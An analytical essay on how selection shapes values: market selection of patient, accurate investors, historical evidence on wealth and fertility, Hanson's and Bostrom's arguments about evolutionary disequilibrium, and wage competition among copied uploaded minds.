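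Suppose that each of them stakes 100. There is then 110 on heads and 90 on tails, and the holders of the winning tickets share the whole 200. If the coin lands heads, Ada gets 109 and Ben gets 91. If it lands tails, Ada gets 89 and Ben gets 111. Heads multiplies the ratio of Ada's wealth to Ben's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, however the wealth was divided before the toss. The average change in the logarithm of the ratio is

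0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

per round. At that rate, the ratio of Ben's wealth to Ada's halves about every 34 rounds. Luck can hide this for some time. If they start level, Ben is still ahead after 100 tosses in about 18 per cent of cases, but after 1,000 tosses he is ahead in fewer than one case in 1,000.

Ben can make up for his mistake by reinvesting more. His wealth is multiplied in every round by the fraction he reinvests, so he keeps pace with Ada if that fraction is e^0.020 times hers, or about 2 per cent larger. This small increase can require a large cut in consumption. If Ada reinvests 95 per cent of her wealth, Ben has to reinvest 96.9 per cent, which leaves him 3.1 per cent of his wealth to consume per round instead of 5 per cent. If Ada reinvests more than about 98 per cent, Ben can't keep pace, because he would have to reinvest more than all his wealth.

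The price of a ticket on heads is the average of the two beliefs, weighted by wealth. It starts at 0.55 and moves towards 0.60 as Ada gets richer. Blume and Easley point out that the price changes exactly as a Bayesian's probability would, though neither investor changes their mind. But if Ben reinvests 97.5 per cent and Ada reinvests 95, he ends up with nearly all the wealth and the price settles at 0.50. The market then selects the more patient investor along with his false belief about the coin.

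### The survival index

The general result gives each investor a survival index:

s = ln β − Σ p ln(p/q)

Here β is the discount factor, the weight an investor gives to satisfaction in the next round relative to this one. In the logarithmic case it is also the fraction of wealth reinvested. The sum runs over the possible outcomes, where p is the true probability of each and q is the probability the investor assigns to it. This sum, known as relative entropy, is zero if the investor's beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. For Ben it is the 0.020 above. Any investor whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning their consumption goes to zero.

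Blume and Easley's proof starts from how investors choose what to buy. An investor buys consumption for each possible future until the last unit is worth its price. That worth is the unit's marginal utility (the satisfaction it adds) multiplied by the discount factor for that date and by the probability the investor gives to that future. Because everybody faces the same prices, the ratio of Ben's marginal utility to Ada's along the history that actually happens must equal a constant times (β_A/β_B)^t, times the probability Ada gave to that history divided by the probability Ben gave to it. Over many rounds, the logarithm of this ratio grows at the rate s_A − s_B. If Ada's index is higher, the ratio increases without limit. Her marginal utility cannot fall to zero, because the economy's resources limit how much she can consume. Ben's must therefore go to infinity, which happens only if his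 consumption goes to zero.

The index does not include attitudes to risk. A 1992 paper by the same authors, summarised in Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), gave a different account of selection. If everyone has the same rule for saving, the investors who maximise the expected logarithm of the next round's outcome end up with all the wealth. If nobody does that, the most accurate forecasters need not do best, since an accurate investor may still bet too timidly or too boldly. But when investors choose how much to save as well as how to bet, and can trade on every outcome, those who are equally patient survive only if their beliefs are as accurate as anyone's.

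Expected return is missing from the index as well. Suppose that a bookmaker, rather than other investors, takes bets on the coin at fixed even odds. Three people start with 1 each and stake their whole fortune every round, and differ only in how they split it:

| Share of stake on heads | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected wealth after 100 tosses | 1 | 50 | 2,200 |
| Wealth if 60 of the 100 tosses are heads | 1 | 7.5 | 0.8 |

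The boldest bettor has by far the highest expected wealth but typically ends up poorer than at the start. The earlier comparison of Bold and Steady, which measured fitness in offspring, showed the same gap between averages and long-run growth.

When fitness was measured in offspring, Bold could survive if its members' luck was independent. Bradford DeLong, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued similarly in 1991 that most overconfident investors will be ruined, but a lucky few will gain wealth fast enough to raise the group's share. Blume and Easley reply that this works only with an infinite number of investors. In any finite group, every overconfident investor's share of wealth eventually falls towards zero, so the group's share does too.

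Offspring and capital differ here because a growing type spreads its risk over more members, while a fortune that grows a millionfold still depends on one person's bets. The fortune would gain the same protection only if somebody kept dividing it into parts that took separate risks, as investors do when they diversify.

### Where the result fails

The theorem requires complete markets, meaning that investors can buy or sell a claim on every possible outcome. Blume and Easley construct an economy where this condition fails and the better forecaster loses. Two investors buy the same asset, which doubles their money every round. One knows this, and the other always expects the money to triple. Both save more when they expect a higher return, so the optimist reinvests 3/8 of his wealth each round and the realist only 1/4. The ratio of the optimist's wealth to the realist's therefore grows by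 half each round. If they start with equal wealth, the realist has less than 2 per cent of the total after ten rounds.

The realist can't bet against the optimist, because the asset is the only thing on sale. If there were also a ticket that paid out only when the money tripled, the optimist would buy it and lose to the realist every time. The realist also makes no mistake in how much she saves. At the return she correctly expects, she would rather consume now, and so she gives up her share of the wealth.

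The theorem also assumes that the economy doesn't grow without limit. With steady growth, an investor's index gains a term equal to the growth rate multiplied by a number that describes how slowly the investor tires of extra consumption. That number is 0 if satisfaction is logarithmic and 1/2 if it rises with the square root of consumption. If Ben were the square-root type and Ada the logarithmic type, growth of a little over 4 per cent a round would be enough for Ben to win despite his mistake, because he is less discouraged from saving by the prospect of already having plenty later. Kogan, Ross and colleagues find that markets eliminate poor forecasters if either total resources or relative risk aversion is bounded, but that this result can't be extended to a much broader class of models. Their result presumably compares investors with the same tastes, since Ada and Ben both have bounded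 risk aversion and Ben can still win.

Suppose a third investor begins by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely and learns from each toss. After 1,000 tosses, of which 600 are heads, Ada is about 26 times as rich as the learner if they started with equal wealth and saved equally, and several hundred million times as rich as Ben. The learner's beliefs converge on the truth, but the losses made on the way keep growing, roughly as half the logarithm of the number of tosses. The learner's share therefore still goes to zero against an investor whose fixed belief happens to be right. The theory is less settled for investors who learn. Blume and Easley's 2006 paper in *Econometrica* gave a general condition for an investor to vanish that allowed for both learning and different discount factors, but Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, showed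 with a counterexample that it is incorrect. The example of Ada and Ben relies only on the result for fixed beliefs, which has the separate proof given above.

The more serious gap for an argument about values may be that these investors live for ever. Real fortunes pass to heirs, who may be less patient than the people who built them. Suppose the wealth of patient families grows by 2 per cent a year relative to everyone else's, or by a factor of 1.8 over a thirty-year generation. If more than about 45 per cent of that wealth then goes to heirs who spend like everyone else, the share in patient hands shrinks from one generation to the next, even though it rises every year within a generation.

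Blume and Easley call their models "distinctly not biological" and say the biological metaphor is opaque about what corresponds to genetic transmission. They also leave out people learning from one another, because they think trading in developed financial markets is probably much faster than learning. They expect imitation to matter more in a slow market, such as housing in Ithaca, New York. People's values seem likely to change more slowly than share prices, but a thirty-year generation gives them plenty of time to change.

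In the models, people can also sell claims on all their future earnings, so an investor's consumption can fall to zero. Real lenders usually can't take a borrower's lifetime wages, so an impatient person who has spent an inheritance can still live, and pursue whatever they care about, on what they earn. But this protection is limited by the wage, which would fall if capital came to do the same work more cheaply.

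### What the wealth is for

Within its limits, selection on shares of wealth favours patience and accuracy. The index has no term for what people consume, so Ada's would be the same whether she spent her money on racehorses or on hospitals. Blume and Easley note that if two surviving investors have identical beliefs, they must also have identical discount factors, and the ratio between what they consume then stays within fixed limits for ever. So if a racehorse owner and a hospital patron are equally patient and equally well informed, neither will drive out the other. Chance doesn't separate them the way it separates Frank's fluctuating types, because their beliefs lead them to take much the same risks.

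In this model, accuracy matters only for things that people can bet on. Someone with a false belief about interest rates loses money, while a false belief about the afterlife does financial harm only if it affects how much they save or which assets they buy.

But people's purposes often determine when they have to spend their money. Somebody who wants to feed people who are hungry this year has to spend it now, while somebody who wants to endow a cathedral for the next millennium can let it grow. If both act on their values, the second will grow steadily richer relative to the first, without being greedier or caring less about other people. Scruples about investing can have the same effect. An investor who refuses to hold tobacco shares, and loses 2 per cent of her capital in each round as a result, falls behind about as fast as Ben does. These values affect who accumulates capital only through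 how much they cost and when the money has to be spent.

Every investor in the theorem has a discount factor below 1 and wants wealth in order to consume. The economy has a fixed size and all its output is consumed each round, so the survivors consume a growing share as the impatient and the mistaken drop out. A patient patron of hospitals who outlasted everyone else would spend the economy's whole output on hospitals and whatever else she valued. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that wealth will end up with people who care only about accumulating more of it. To reach that conclusion, one would have to add investors who never want to spend and explain where they come from.

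## Whether wealth turns into descendants

If patient families come to own most of the world's capital, whether their descendants also make up most of its population depends on how the number of surviving children changes with wealth. Historians and demographers have measured this relationship across five centuries and found that richer people had more surviving children in some periods and fewer in others.

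### What English wills show

In pre-industrial England, richer men tended to have larger families. In *Survival of the Richest*, Clark and Hamilton (2006) found from wills dated 1585 to 1638 that the richest testators left twice as many children as the poorest. *Malthus and Darwin*, a draft chapter of the economic historian Gregory Clark's book *A Farewell to Alms*, gives figures for 2,731 men's wills from 1580 to 1640. Men who bequeathed less than £25 typically left fewer than two children, and those who bequeathed £1,000 or more left over four. Clark estimates that a man had to leave 2.07 children for two of them to reach sixteen, so the poorest were not replacing themselves.

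Poor men might have left some children out of their wills because they had nothing to give them. Clark argues that they would have left out daughters first, yet the wills name 1.04 sons for every daughter, close to the 1.03 he would expect if no children were omitted. The pattern also holds when he counts only whether a man named any child.

Clark and Cummins, in *Malthus to Modernity*, extended the sample to 14,865 men who died between 1500 and 1914. Among husbands and widowers who had married before 1780, the richest tenth left 4.2 surviving children on average and the poorest tenth 2.4. Among those who married later, the average was about 3.2 at every level of wealth. Their estimates by thirds show where the change came from:

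| | Poorest third | Middle third | Richest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births, marriages before 1780 | 4.23 | 4.87 | 5.76 |
| Surviving children, marriages before 1780 | 2.54 | 3.21 | 3.86 |
| Births, marriages from 1780 | 4.74 | 4.28 | 4.24 |
| Surviving children, marriages from 1780 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 3.10 |

Before 1780, rich men had more surviving children mainly because they fathered more. Their children were also somewhat more likely to survive, but this explains only about a tenth of the difference.

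Other historians dispute how far up the social scale the advantage went. De la Croix, Schneider and Weisdorf (2017), in *Childlessness, Celibacy and Net Fertility in Pre-Industrial England*, take account of people who never married or had no children, and conclude that the middle class did best. Clark and Cummins's marriage figures are evidence against this, since about 12 per cent of the richest men whose wills they studied seem never to have married, against 20 per cent of the poorest. But childless widowers can be mistaken for bachelors in wills. Clark himself treats the aristocracy as an exception. It barely replaced itself between 1480 and 1679, partly because so many of its men died violently.

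Turning wealth into children also uses it up. If a man divides £1,000 equally among four children, and each adds nothing and divides their share equally among four more, every grandchild gets £62.50. Clark describes a society of constant downward mobility, in which the sons of merchants became petty traders and the sons of large landowners became smallholders. The advantage in fertility also shrank. The children of the two richest groups had about 50 per cent more children each than the children of the poorest, rather than the nearly 100 per cent more expected if they had fully inherited the advantage. So descendants of rich men gradually made up more of England's population, but many of these descendants were not rich.

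### When small families became the rule

*Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* (2020) notes that wealthier people, particularly men, often have more children in small-scale and traditional societies. It also notes that many studies find no link or a negative one, especially where people depend more on markets. For example, *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* (2022) found that among Chilean women past childbearing age, those of higher social position had fewer children.

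Daniel Vining called this mismatch the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology in *Social versus reproductive success* (1986). Sociobiologists assumed that people exploit favourable conditions to leave more descendants. The evidence Vining reviewed showed an inverse relationship between reproductive fitness and "endowment", which included wealth and success.

One possible explanation is that parents with few children can give each of them more education and property, which might eventually lead to more descendants. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan suggested instead that people evolved to pursue wealth and status because these used to predict how many of their children would survive and reproduce, and that people still pursue them even though nearly all children now survive. On his view, wealth was a good proxy for reproduction until conditions changed, as food was for the bird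 until hawks started to hunt it.

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested these explanations on 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, and on all their registered descendants up to 2009. After adjustments for social position and circumstances at birth, people whose parents had one or two children did better than people whose parents had seven or more, by 0.33 standard deviations in school marks, 0.96 in university entry and 0.21 in family income. These advantages shrank over the next two generations, but most were still visible.

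Smaller families did not lead to more descendants. To measure long-term fitness, Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, and weighted this by relatedness: a half for a child of the original cohort member, a quarter for a grandchild, and so on. The cohort member's number of children strongly predicted the total. Bolund (2017) notes that large families did not reduce the survival, mating success or reproductive success of grandchildren or great-grandchildren. Collins points out in *Socioeconomic status versus fitness* that investing in fewer children can increase fitness only if it produces extra children at some point. If a couple have two children rather than four, each of the two must have twice as many children as each of the four would have had for the couple to have the same number of grandchildren.

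Four generations may be too few to show a benefit from high status. James Boone and Karen Kessler argued in 1999 that status could help a family line in rare catastrophes, when the well-connected survive and others don't. That is possible, but the catastrophes would have to be severe. If large-family and small-family lines start out equal, and the large-family lines grow by 10 per cent more in each generation, they are 2.6 times as large after ten generations. To cancel that lead, a famine once every ten generations would have to kill about 60 per cent of the people in the large-family lines and nobody in the small-family lines, and nothing like that happened in Sweden after 1915.

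Small families also have an advantage only per person. Seven siblings who each earn a little less than an only child still earn far more in total. If we measure a family line's success by its total earnings, the large family probably does better by this measure too. Inherited capital is different, because dividing a fortune among more heirs doesn't increase it.

### Richer Swedes have more children again

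The negative link between income and fertility may have been temporary. In *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing* (2022), the demographer Martin Kolk used tax and birth registers for Swedes born between 1940 and 1970 and added up each person's income from age 20 to as late as 60. This avoids the distortion that comes from measuring income at a single age, since mothers often earn less while their children are small.

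Men in the lowest income brackets had fewer than 1.5 children on average by the age of 50, and men in the higher brackets had well over two. Income and number of children were positively linked for men in every cohort. For women, the link was negative among those born in 1940 but positive among those born in 1960. *Trading off or having it all?* (Boschini, Håkanson and colleagues, 2011) had found a similar pattern among Swedes born between 1945 and 1962. Careers and families increasingly went together for men, and the trade-off between them eased for women.

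These incomes include child allowances and parental leave, which go mainly to mothers. When Kolk counts only earnings from work in *Income and fertility*, the link for women becomes positive only among those born in the 1970s. Much of the pattern also comes from poor people who have no children, and Kolk suspects that children are becoming a luxury some people can't afford. His figures don't establish that money causes the difference, since whatever helps a man keep a job may also help him find a partner. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compared brothers who had taken the army's intelligence test. Those in the lowest category had 0.58 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, and those in the highest had 0.14 more, so differences between families can't be the whole explanation.

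Kolk expects the positive link to appear in more countries this century, and cites consistent findings from the United States and Finland. But he acknowledges that the link may depend on Sweden's support for working parents.

Even if he is right, having a small family would be a poor way to get more descendants. Prosperous Swedish men had perhaps 50% more children than the poorest, but parents who halve their family need each child to have twice as many children to end up with the same number of grandchildren. In Uppsala, growing up in a small family also raised income far too little to move most people from the bottom of the income distribution to the top.

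The more important limit is that rich people convert so little of their wealth into descendants. An English merchant with four surviving children may have had nearly as many as he and his wife could manage. A Swedish executive with two or three could afford to raise many more, but doesn't want to. Wealth and fertility are positively related in both cases, but only the merchant looks much like someone using his wealth to maximise descendants.

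### The dream-time argument

In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), Hanson bases a forecast on this gap. He argues that people in rich societies can, for a brief period, act on "wildly false beliefs and non-adaptive values" without suffering much for it. In his account, our ancestors also had many illusions, but these were adapted to their circumstances and rarely did them much harm. He expects our distant descendants to live near subsistence again, behave adaptively, and remember our time as a "dreamtime", a word he borrows from accounts of Aboriginal belief.

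Part of his explanation is that wealth makes mistakes less harmful. He also thinks people evolved to spend more on display in good times, through charity, medicine, morals and patriotism, because allies and reputation were the investments most likely to last until bad times came. The whole modern era is a good time by our ancestors' standards, so we spend on display constantly. Drugs, advertising and professional storytelling also affect us more powerfully than anything our minds evolved to deal with.

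Hanson argues from arithmetic that the period will end. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, while our galaxy has some 10⁷⁰ atoms. Groups such as the Hutterites, the Hmong and the Mormons already grow much faster than the populations around them. Unless strong central controls prevent it, he argues, such groups will eventually outgrow the economy and reduce income per person to near subsistence. He still expects people to be basically happy.

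The number of atoms limits population as well as income, so the limit alone doesn't imply that people will be poor. A stationary population could stay rich indefinitely. The argument depends on some groups growing until poverty stops them, and on nobody preventing that growth. One commenter on the post doubted that fertility would remain unrestricted wherever growth caused trouble for the people in charge.

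A reply on Econlib (2009), an economics website, accepts that less fertile people will become a small fraction of the population but adds that their number need not fall. This is true as long as they replace themselves. At 1.5 children per woman, which is typical of many rich countries, each generation is a little over 70 per cent as large as the one before, and after ten generations the group is only about 4 per cent of its original size.

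Hanson is less convincing when he groups false beliefs and non-adaptive values together as "delusions". Someone who pays for a medicine that doesn't work has made a mistake, but a woman who would rather play the cello than have a fourth child may fully understand the consequences. Her choice is maladaptive when measured in descendants, though she has no obligation to use that measure.

Wealth also keeps people from dying of their choices, but those choices are still subject to selection. When nearly every child survives, selection acts almost entirely through differences in the number of births, which can be large. Selection may therefore already be strong in the dream time, and we don't notice its effects because nobody starves. In *dreamtime drift* (2024), Hanson writes that he hadn't reflected on how hard and painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be, a problem he has since pursued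 in his work on cultures.

### Bostrom's disequilibrium

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) makes a more cautious argument from the same mismatch. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would probably do best to donate all the sperm he could to sperm banks. Few men do, because people evolved to want sex and to care for children, and have no great desire for reproductive success in the abstract. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium.

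The sperm bank illustrates well what people want, but it doesn't reliably show what would spread, because a donor succeeds when few other men compete with him for a limited number of recipients. If every man donated, the average man would gain no extra descendants.

Bostrom says that if technology and society were "magically frozen", people would probably evolve preferences better suited to the new conditions. They might come to want descendants for their own sake or develop an instinctive aversion to birth control. Cultural adaptation might happen faster, through the spread of ideas that favour large families. His example is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and regards high fertility as a divine blessing. He reports that the average Hutterite woman has nine children.

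Conditions will change, and Bostrom assumes otherwise only to show the direction of selection. He also notes that human reproduction is slow, a limit that instant copying would remove.

### Will large families come back?

The prediction that high fertility will return depends on whether children resemble their parents in fertility. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that genetic differences account for. Bostrom cites a study of Australian twins by Katherine Kirk and colleagues (2001), who estimated the heritability of women's reproductive fitness at about 39 per cent. Roman Catholic women had about 20 per cent higher fitness than women of other religions, and women with a university education had 35 per cent lower fitness than those with less than seven years of schooling. Yet religion and education explained only 1 and 2 per cent of the variation, respectively.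 Felix Tropf and colleagues (2015) looked at DNA directly and attributed about 10 per cent of the variation in women's number of children to common genetic variants.

Collins and Lionel Page (2019) estimated how heritable fertility would change population forecasts. The United Nations assumed that fertility in countries with small families would settle around a long-term level. Collins and Page instead assumed that children partly inherit their parents' tendency to have more or fewer children. In their model, fertility rises because children from large families make up a disproportionate share of the next generation, and world population ends up larger than the UN forecast.

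Suppose half of all women have one child and half have three. The average is two, but three-quarters of the children come from the larger families, so the average child grows up in a family with 2.5 children. If daughters keep a fifth of the difference between their mother's family size and the average, the next generation has an average of 2.1 children. Fertility after that depends on which average the daughters return towards. If it is the average of their mothers' generation, as it would be if the resemblance were genetic, the gains add up, and fertility reaches about 2.5 after five generations. If housing costs, schooling and contraception keep bringing everyone back towards two, fertility levels off at about 2.1.

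The same resemblance between mothers and daughters in one generation is compatible with both outcomes. Genetic effects on fertility also depend on conditions. For example, a gene that makes people careless with contraceptive pills would lead to larger families until a long-acting implant replaced the pill. *Current global status of male reproductive health* (2024) suggests that selection on genes for high fertility has weakened, and that assisted conception may keep genes for poor fertility in the population. Those claims mainly concern people's ability to conceive, whereas the prediction is mostly about how many children they want. Birth rates in most rich countries have fallen further since Collins and Page published their paper. This doesn't refute a process that works over generations, but it shows how easily faster changes can outweigh it.

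Another objection is that children leave high-fertility groups. This objection is stronger against moderately fertile groups than against the Hutterites. If a group has nine children per woman while everyone else has two, a small group's share of the population grows as long as it keeps more than two in nine of its children. Even if half of them leave and then have two children each, the group's share rises to about 36 per cent before levelling off.

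It may matter more that the groups themselves change. Hutterite families have become much smaller since the 1950s, when researchers collected the figures behind Bostrom's example. In Utah, where Mormons are the largest religious group, women had more than 2.5 children each around the time Hanson wrote, and now have fewer than two. Small groups can also buy farmland without much affecting its price, which they couldn't do if they made up half the population. The prediction can therefore come true even if every existing group eventually changes its habits, as long as some group has large families at any given time and enough of its children go on to do the same.

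### Owners and ancestors

If people with different values have very different numbers of children, the present mix of values is probably not an equilibrium. This supports Hanson and Bostrom against anyone who assumes that today's values must be competitive because they are common. But we can't predict from these differences how the mix will change, because the ranking of groups by fertility has changed within a few decades.

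The mismatch weakens more seriously the idea that the rich will inherit the future, at least if that means the people of the future will be their descendants. Selection on shares of wealth could still leave a few patient families owning most of the capital, and having few heirs would help them avoid dividing it. But most people would then descend from other families. Hutterite colonies hold their property in common, so their members have almost no personal wealth. They would rank near the bottom by private fortune, but for much of the twentieth century they had one of the highest birth rates ever recorded.

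## Copies: wages and selection in an economy of uploaded minds

Rich people today turn little of their wealth into children, because children take years to raise and most people don't want many. An upload could be copied as soon as somebody paid for the hardware, and the copy would be a trained adult with the original's memories and opinions. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) argued that such copying would make Darwinian selection a powerful influence on human values again and push wages down to roughly the cost of staying in existence.

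Hanson assumes that people learn to model small parts of the brain, such as synapses and cells, before they learn to design an equally capable mind from scratch. They could then reproduce a whole brain in software without understanding how it thinks, much as a programmer can move a program to a new kind of computer without knowing how the program works. His uploads therefore have ordinary human abilities and motives, and employers want many of them because no cheaper kind of mind can do their work.

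### How cheap copying lowers wages

Hanson's example is an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, her husband and her paintings, and the copy would have to start afresh. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough for its life to be worth living. If wages are high enough, she agrees even if the copy has to borrow the money for its own hardware and repay it from its earnings.

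Every new copy of an uploaded contract lawyer adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers the wage a little. Uploads who are willing to copy themselves keep doing so until the wage reaches the lowest level they would accept for a copy. Most lawyers might refuse to copy themselves, but that would leave more jobs for the copies of those who don't. Hanson concludes that a few willing uploads could bring wages down, and that a large share of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one person.

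Suppose the wage in a trade is 100/√N when N copies work in it, and running a copy costs 1. With 100 copies the wage is 10, so one more copy earns about ten times what it costs. Copying continues until the wage falls to 1, at N = 10,000. Now suppose every template, meaning every mind that can be copied, refuses to work for less than 2. Copying then stops at N = 2,500, and each copy has 1 left over after paying for its hardware.

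One template willing to accept a wage of 1 undoes this restraint. If each of its copies decides for itself whether to copy again, they take the existing jobs at slightly less than 2 and keep multiplying until there are 10,000 of them. But the clan, meaning all the copies of that template, would do better by agreeing to stop at N = 2,500, where its total surplus, N(100/√N − 1) = 100√N − N, is highest. A disciplined clan would therefore undercut everyone else very slightly, take all 2,500 jobs and keep the wage near 2, unless a second clan was also willing to accept 1, in which case competition between them would bring the wage down to 1.

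Hanson's later versions of the argument allow for this. He told Gizmodo that the wage for a job has to cover the hardware for an em (his later word for an upload), the em's share of the training costs, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete. Training adds little to the wage in a large clan, because the copies split the cost. If training costs 1,000 and benefits 10,000 copies, each has to earn back only 0.1.

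In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates that almost all wages would be within about a factor of four of hardware costs once 1,000 people had become templates for copying and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds were available. The number of templates matters because people willing to have their copies work for very low wages may be rare. If one person in a hundred would accept wages that only cover their copies' hardware costs, ten templates have only about a 10 per cent chance of including one, while 1,000 will almost certainly include several.

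This assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing, according to a passage the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib when the book came out. According to the same passage, talent would mostly stop earning extra pay, since the most skilled em can be as plentiful as any other. A brilliant lawyer would have more copies than a mediocre one, rather than a higher wage.

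Wages "near subsistence" could allow quite different lives. A 2016 review on the blog Bayesian Investor questions whether Hanson means 50 per cent above subsistence or 1 per cent above, and suggests he hints at the former. A copy could spend a third of its income as it likes at the higher wage, and about a hundredth at the lower.

Low wages don't make the economy as a whole poor. If the wage equals what the last copy adds to output, total output in the example is 200√N, which divides up as follows:

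| | Copying stops at 2,500 | Copying stops at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | 2 | 1 |
| Total output | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost of hardware | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Left for the copies | 2,500 | 0 |
| Left for owners of land and other capital | 5,000 | 10,000 |

Output minus hardware costs rises from 7,500 to 10,000, but the owners gain 5,000 and the copies lose 2,500. Hanson therefore advises anyone who might live to see uploads to hold shares and property rather than rely on wages. He thinks almost everybody could be better off if they owned enough of these assets before uploads arrive.

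### Copies, clans and owners

The bioethicist James Hughes wanted to redistribute wealth to the poor in Hanson's upload economy. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), Hanson replied that it isn't clear who the poor would be. Copies in the largest clans have the least wealth each, but their clans are the richest if we measure wealth by the number of copies. Humans have far larger incomes than uploads, but many humans might have less relative to what they need to live on.

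Most ems in *The Age of Em* are temporary copies that exist for one short task. Such a copy typically leaves no successors, so its reproductive success is zero, even if its clan makes millions like it and dominates the trade. The clan is therefore a better unit than the individual copy for tracking which values are spreading.

But a clan with a million copies and no savings is in a weak position. *“Evicting” brain emulations*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Hanson writes, describes a server farm of millions of programmers, all copies of one template called Alice. When a new programming language replaces the one they know, copies of Bob can do the work more cheaply. If the Bobs get 5 per cent more value out of the same hardware, they can pay 5 per cent more rent. The Alices already spend everything they earn on rent, so they cannot match that and all lose their hardware. An upload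 who has never made a copy but owns shares in the server farm collects rent from the Alices and then from the Bobs.

Hanson expects the same lineages to end up with the most wealth and the most copies. He thinks selection would favour uploads whose values lead them to seek the best long-term return on all their investments, including copies, skills and leisure. Uploads who were too reluctant to copy themselves would lose ground. Those who copied themselves because they enjoyed it would become more numerous at first, but would later decline in both number and wealth. In the example, if one clan ran 12,000 copies, the wage would be 0.91 and the clan would have to draw about 1,050 from its savings each round to pay for hardware.

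This prediction assumes that lineages keep the returns on their own copies. The Overcoming Bias post argues that much of the return would go to the investors who choose which minds to scan and train, and to hardware owners, who can rent to anyone. The number of copies in a lineage would then depend on how much the lineage earns for these investors and owners.

An investor might also make a million copies of someone who never wanted any. Hanson describes an extreme case in which pirates steal one copy of an upload and millions of illicit copies end up working as slaves, which would give the victim high fitness if fitness were measured by number of copies.

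Which values spread therefore depends on who decides about copying. If uploads decide, a liking for copies and a willingness to work for low wages will spread. If lenders decide, they will choose people likely to repay, and Hanson expects them to look for capable candidates with "the most extreme and pliable values". If slave-owners decide, obedience matters a great deal, and whether the template wanted copies hardly matters.

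Caplan made obedience central to a longer critique on Econlib (2016). He asked why ems wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life. Hanson predicts many details of em life by analogy with ordinary people, and Caplan thinks such strong selection would make most of those predictions wrong. If Caplan is right, copying would erode more of our values than Hanson expects.

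Outside investors also strengthen the otherwise weak link between wealth and descendants, because an investor who wants no copies of himself can still spend his money on copies of someone else.

### Exact copies

If a copy has exactly the values of its original, the transmission term in the Price equation is zero at the moment of copying. Exact copying also leaves no variation in values within the clan for selection to act on. If every Alice spends a tenth of her time on chess, none can be copied more than the others because she cares less about it.

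Selection can still act between clans. If the Bobs don't play chess and multiply faster as a result, the Alices become an ever smaller share of the population, though each of them loves chess as much as the first one did. A human family could have survived by changing, since some of Alice's children might have lost interest in chess and prospered. Exact copies can't change in this way, so the future of a value depends on how well the clans that started with it do.

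Most of Hanson's argument is about this kind of sorting. He expects the dominant values to be those of the few initial uploads who are willing to work for the lowest wages. After that, values can change only as fast as people change with age or under extreme circumstances. Sorting alone would therefore produce a world full of copies of the most competitive people who were scanned. They might be unusually hard-working but would still be recognisable people. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects ems to lose some of their inclination towards art, sex or parenting, but thinks they are unlikely to lose any major human capacity entirely.

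Values can erode further only if new variants appear, which can happen even when copying is exact. Copies have different experiences as soon as they start running, and Hanson suspects that a member of a million-copy family would try especially hard to be different. Experimenters could also alter a mind with the equivalent of drugs, or even torture it, and rerun the experiment from the same starting point until they liked the result. Bostrom grants that uploads could check a copy against its original before running it, but he points out that learning, enhancement and new combinations of mental parts could still produce unexpected kinds of mind.

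### Bostrom's workers and modules

In his 2004 essay, Bostrom describes two ways this could go badly, without predicting either. He aims to undermine confidence that evolution will keep leading somewhere good.

In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the unit of selection is a whole mind that works. People now spend time on jokes, love, games and music because a tendency to do so helped their ancestors. Bostrom asks why these activities should still increase fitness when the fittest life might be endless drudgery to improve the eighth decimal of some measure of output. The agents that lose out are the ones he calls eudaemonic, which stay conscious and spend resources on activities they value for their own sake. Bostrom assumes that some people alive today would give up leisure and make many copies of themselves if they could, so sorting among existing minds could go far toward producing this scenario.

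"The Mindless Outsourcers" changes its unit of competition partway through. At first, uploads compete as whole minds, and those who buy in skills do better than those who do everything themselves. An upload might rent an arithmetic module for its accounts, then a language module to express its thoughts, and finally an executive module to run its life. Modules that meet a common standard work with more partners, so they earn more. By the end, modules succeed or fail instead of whole minds. A person could be the source of the world's most popular language module without any of their values surviving, because customers want only the language skills.

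Bostrom imagines that this could lead to a rich and technologically advanced society with nobody in it whose welfare matters. That would require separate modules to outperform whole minds and the resulting combinations to lack consciousness. He admits that modules may work well only when they fit one another closely, in which case the best combinations might be about as complex as a human mind, but he sees no strong reason to count on this. He shows that efficiency does not guarantee consciousness, but not that competition would remove it.

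*The Age of Em* excludes the outsourcers by assuming that brains remain too poorly understood to reorganise beyond a limited set of tweaks. In 1994 Hanson said that the upload era would end once people could split off parts of minds. So he and Bostrom disagree less than they seem to, because Hanson is mainly describing a period when a whole mind is the smallest thing anyone can usefully copy, and Bostrom is asking what happens afterwards.

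### Superorganisms

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that selection would favour superorganisms, which are groups of related uploads whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Exact copies have a relatedness of 1 in Hamilton's rule, so a sacrifice that reduces one copy's reproduction by less than it increases another's would always raise the total number of copies. Copies would not necessarily be willing to make that sacrifice, so selection could produce superorganisms only if some templates (the minds being copied) were willing.

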